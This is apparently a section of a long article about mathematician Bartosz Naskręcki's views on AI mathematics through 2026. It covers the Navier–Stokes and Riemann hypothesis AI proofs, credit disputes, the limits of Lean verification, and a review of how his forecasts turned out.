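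He is partly responsible for the confusion, since "curated for about 20 years" were his own words. FrontierMath was announced only in November 2024, so he could not have spent 20 years designing a question for it. The phrase makes more sense as a description of the expertise behind the problem, which Polskie Radio had put at 15 years of research in 2025. Garry's List also reports, again without a source, that he had proved the underlying result about eight years earlier in an unpublished paper and made it harder for the benchmark, which would fit his description of the problem as buried scientific work.

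The other claim is that Naskręcki was a sceptic who changed his mind. NDTV wrote that he had believed for years that such tasks were beyond AI. Garry's List wrote that he had staked his reputation on this and then "reversed his position completely". Both accounts rest on the "advanced calculator" line from his university's July 2025 press release. They leave out his forecasts from that summer that a model would prove a serious conjecture by 2028 and that AI would saturate Tier 4 within two to three years. In Nauka w Polsce's September interview, *Dr Naskręcki* (2026), he said he had bet colleagues a year earlier that the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, would be solved around July 2026.

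He recalled the bet only after winning it, so it is weaker evidence than the published forecasts. But those alone show that he had expected AI to solve problems like his, though he was surprised by how soon it happened. In his longer March post he wrote that progress had gone "far beyond my expectations from last year", and that a huge pool of questions and ideas was still out of the models' reach.

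## Naskręcki on AI proofs and the future of mathematicians in 2026

In his talks of May and June 2026, Naskręcki was more cautious about AI than in his first post on GPT-5.4. In the abstract of *Mathematical discovery in the age of AI* (2026), an online talk for AI Safety Poland on 28 May, he repeated his point from a year earlier that new techniques worked very well for some types of reasoning but "still fail completely in others". This time he also planned to ask whether the end of scientific institutions was near.

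In his slides for a talk in Warsaw on 8 June, *Will AI replace our minds?* (2026), he wrote that AI is strong at combining known techniques into new proposals and at searching quickly through variants, examples and counterexamples. He added that it does not guarantee novelty or depth, because it cannot reliably judge whether a proposal is new, important and correct. In August 2025 he had said that AI could not create new concepts at all. The June slides leave open the possibility that a model might produce one, but a person would have to recognise it.

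He thought mathematics suited AI because definitions and proofs follow recurring rules and a calculation or test often shows clearly whether an answer is right. But much of the talk was about how checks can mislead. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39 and then fails at 40, where it equals 41². Three of GPT-5.4's runs on his own problem had similarly gone wrong by extrapolating from small cases. The number 341 passes a standard test for primes, since 2³⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341, yet it is 11 × 31. He advised his audience to leave calculations, drafts and tests to AI but to remain responsible for understanding and checking the result.

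### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered Millennium Prizes of $1 million each in 2000. The problem is whether a three-dimensional fluid flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that it need not. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The vortex's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite. Around 10,000 agents, copies of the model that could run code and exchange messages, found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize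 Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

Naskręcki commented the next day at an economic forum in Karpacz, Poland. Nauka w Polsce's *Karpacz/ Ekspert o rozwiązaniu problemu Naviera-Stokesa* (2026) quotes him calling the proof "an absolute breakthrough" because mathematicians now had a tool that could solve the hardest problems they could imagine. He was ready to cross Navier–Stokes off the list of seven Millennium Prize problems, leaving five, but warned that traditional confirmation would take a long time. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the Clay Institute requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance before it considers paying the prize. OpenAI has said it will not claim it.

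In an interview with PAP that Nauka w Polsce published on 13 September, Naskręcki said he had won his bet that the problem would be solved around July 2026, but that the proof still surprised him. He said people had suddenly acquired a tool that was catching up with them in thinking, the one thing they had believed made them unique in the universe.

Naskręcki compared the effort to the Moon landing. He said it took more than 80 hours of work by 10,000 agents and $15 million for training alone, on top of infrastructure and years of investment. The first two figures match OpenAI's account, but the $15 million is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports only that OpenAI executives said solving the problem cost "millions of dollars". Since $15 million would be very little for training a leading model, he may have meant the cost of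 the run itself.

He also thought OpenAI had done it for publicity and did not particularly care about developing mathematics. In its announcement, OpenAI gave the goal of the release as reporting on its models' progress, which partly supports his view, but it also mentioned helping scientists.

### The dispute over credit

The PAP interviewer said OpenAI had taken up the problem only after reports that people had already solved it, and Naskręcki agreed. Those reports were exaggerated. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity. OpenAI confirms that rumours about the pair prompted its effort on 1 September, but says it learned what they had proved only after finishing its own work.

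Naskręcki said that the mathematicians had used OpenAI's models, so people suspected that their ideas had entered the training of the new one. He called this speculation and said in Karpacz that he did not know all the details. He had looked at the solutions and found them neither identical nor completely separate. He added that research groups working on the same problem often arrive at similar solutions independently.

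OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release or accessed any specific user's data. It considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Scientific American reported that, according to OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, the company's Euler proof used totally different means, but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. This fits Naskręcki's impression but does not show how the similarity arose. The model could have learned the approach from the pair's drafts or from published papers, or found it independently.

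Despite the dispute, Naskręcki still called the result a great achievement of the human intellect and a victory for people working with machines. In Karpacz he had credited many mathematicians, who combined their own knowledge with language models, and said OpenAI simply had the last word.

According to OpenAI, people also took part, but mostly as managers. Its staff chose the problems and moved agents to Navier–Stokes after an early success with the Euler equations. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the best findings from one group of agents to another. The agents worked out the proof and could consult a stored copy of the internet. Naskręcki's phrase is therefore fair to the mathematicians whose published work the agents could read, but it understates how much of the new mathematics the agents produced.

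### What a Lean check settles

OpenAI's paper is 160 pages long, and the interviewer expected reviewers to need months to search it for AI errors. Naskręcki replied that Lean had changed this. He said earlier models had produced "mindless scribbling" that nobody had any right to believe, but for the past few months models had been able to write their proofs as code that a computer can verify. If the code compiles, the argument has no gaps, and people need only check that the theorem's heading is accurate.

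He had explained the reasoning in a July lecture in Hanoi, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (2026). Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which checks the finished proof and rejects any step that does not follow, however unreliable the model that wrote it. However, the kernel checks the proof only against the statement as written in Lean, and does not check whether that statement means what the mathematician intended.

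Naskręcki's example was the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. Someone could instead write in Lean that every prime equal to 4 is odd. Lean accepts a proof of this because no prime equals 4, which makes the statement vacuously true. In the written version, *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, he said the most important misconception to break is the belief that compiled code means correct mathematics.

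For Navier–Stokes, an expert therefore has to compare the Lean statement, and the definitions it relies on, with the Clay Institute's official wording. That is far less work than refereeing 160 pages. In the PAP interview, Naskręcki at first said that Lean guarantees that a statement is correctly formalised, which it cannot do. He corrected this with his remark about the heading.

### Proofs that nobody understands

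Naskręcki worried less about the risk of error than about people knowing that a theorem is true without understanding why. He told PAP that human understanding of the Navier–Stokes proof was weak for now and that mathematicians might study it for years. He expected a flood of AI proofs of all sorts of conjectures. He asked whether people must understand mathematics to use it and whether they must be the ones to develop it, but left both questions open. He said some of his colleagues were beginning to think that doing classical mathematics entirely without AI would soon make no sense.

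In Karpacz he had been more cheerful. He said the proof did not end the role of mathematicians in solving the hardest problems and that, "quite the contrary," this was the moment for them to get intensively involved.

On 16 September he gave a much darker talk at the AI summit of the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology and asked whether there would still be mathematicians in five, ten or twenty years. According to WP Tech's *Sztuczna inteligencja a matematycy. Czy grozi nam ponura przyszłość?* (2026), he imagined an AI mathematician named Daniel. Daniel has read every paper on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work before publication, and solves a seemingly unsolvable problem in 100 hours. Because Daniel can finish what other people have begun, researchers might hide their work from AI, stop using language models and even communicate less with each other.

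In the most pessimistic version, machines solve problems, publish the proofs and review them. People lose access to this knowledge because they do not understand the intermediate steps. There are fewer and fewer mathematicians, and eventually nobody notices that the new results are wrong. At some point a hallucinating AI mistakes a passage of Homer's *Odyssey* for an equation.

Naskręcki offered these as scenarios rather than predictions, and WP Tech mostly paraphrases him, so some details may be the reporter's. The Navier–Stokes dispute already gave researchers a reason for secrecy, since those who suspect a company of training on their drafts may stop entering them into its products. The ending is harder to reconcile with his earlier comments to PAP about Lean, whose kernel would reject a passage of Homer. Errors could still go unnoticed if machines accepted proofs without a formal check,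 or if nobody was left who could tell whether the formal statements meant what they should.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis working with Anthropic's model Claude. GRYOnline.pl's *Przez 167 lat najwięksi matematycy świata nie potrafili rozwiązać tego problemu* reports that the work took six weeks and that the proof has more than 17 million lines of code. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, had well over two million lines in July.

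This time the result was in Naskręcki's own field, number theory. He said in Nauka w Polsce's *Badacz o dowodzie na hipotezę Riemanna* (2026), published on 24 November, that the proof was fully checked and correct, to a standard that traditionally written proofs usually do not reach. But he found its form far from ideal and very hard to understand, and said that mathematicians still lacked a deep understanding of all its ideas. Two days earlier, Nauka w Polsce's *Hipoteza Riemanna i AI. Testy kodu wskazują na jego poprawność* (2026) had reported that independent tests of the code strongly supported the proof but could not replace an understanding of the reasoning.

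Alessandro Masullo had worked on his own attempt at a proof for almost 12 years, reportedly without AI, and had planned to spend another year on the text. His draft went online soon after Alpöge's announcement, and within hours readers using AI had raised objections. Some of the objections may be wrong, but AI was helping people look for errors here, whereas in the Daniel scenario it hides them.

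Naskręcki told PAP that mathematics had undergone a great and deep structural change. He expected AI models to take part in more and more discoveries and probably soon to make some entirely on their own. He had stressed the human role in a July lecture in Hanoi. There he described a large formalisation project in which one AI tool had completed 84 of 88 pieces of the proof, and he warned students not to say that AI had proved it autonomously, because a person had decided what to prove and approved the result.

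He also began building tools to make the Riemann proof easier to read. He published an interactive map of its Lean code that groups related statements and links each to its source, so readers can find the parts on one topic. He wrote that reading the proof was like looking at alien species of animals. He had already been working on a similar project, the website *Machine-checked proofs, opened up for reading* (2026), where by October visitors could follow the dependencies among thousands of checked results in arithmetic. Such maps show which results a theorem depends on, but a mathematician still has to work out why the argument works.

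In September, Naskręcki had expected the Clay Institute to struggle with whom to recognise for a proof that people and machines had produced together. In early December, the institute did not know who should receive the prize for the Riemann hypothesis, according to Geekweek Interia's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* (2026).

### How his forecasts turned out

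By December 2026, events had tested most of what Naskręcki forecast in 2025.

| What he said | When | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model will prove a serious conjecture by 2028 | June 2025 | AI proofs of Navier–Stokes in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in November | Came true early |
| Navier–Stokes will fall around July 2026 | About September 2025, as he later recalled | OpenAI's agents found the proof on 5 September 2026 | Came true, about two months late |
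| AI will saturate Tier 4 in two to three years | August 2025 | The best score was 88% in June 2026 and later 97.6% | Came true about a year early |
| No current model will prove the Riemann hypothesis | August 2025 | Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026 | Not contradicted |

The first forecast was that a model would "completely" prove a conjecture, so it matters how much help the model had. Alpöge worked with Claude for weeks, which might be too much help on a strict reading. OpenAI's agents needed less, but they showed that smooth flows can break down, which is not quite the same as proving a conjecture. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* mentions other candidates from earlier in the year, including an OpenAI model's solution to an Erdős problem from 1946 and Alpöge's use of an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian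 conjecture. With so many such results more than a year before the deadline, it would be pedantic to count the forecast as open. Naskręcki had also expected models to propose their own conjectures and prove them formally. That forecast is undecided, since people had posed all of these problems long before.

The forecast about Tier 4 came true on the revised version of the benchmark. Epoch AI had measured 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro on the old version, where GPT-5.4 later reached 38%. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported on 12 September that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no model had solved before, and that Epoch AI now considered Tier 4 saturated.

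The old and new scores are not directly comparable because Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems in June. If all 19 had wrong stored answers, a perfect model would have scored only about 62% on the old version, so part of the rise comes from the corrections.

In his Hanoi lecture in July, Naskręcki still described FrontierMath as far from saturated, a month after Claude Fable 5 had solved more than 85% of it. He seems to have missed that result, since he called another benchmark essentially saturated at about 90% in the same lecture.

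Naskręcki's Riemann remark concerned the models of August 2025, so Alpöge's discovery with Claude more than a year later does not make it a failed prediction. Naskręcki also deserves no credit for foreseeing the proof, because he had not said when a future model might succeed. His other claim from that interview, that AI "cannot create new concepts", is still undecided. The Riemann proof may contain new concepts, but he says mathematicians do not yet understand its ideas well enough to tell.
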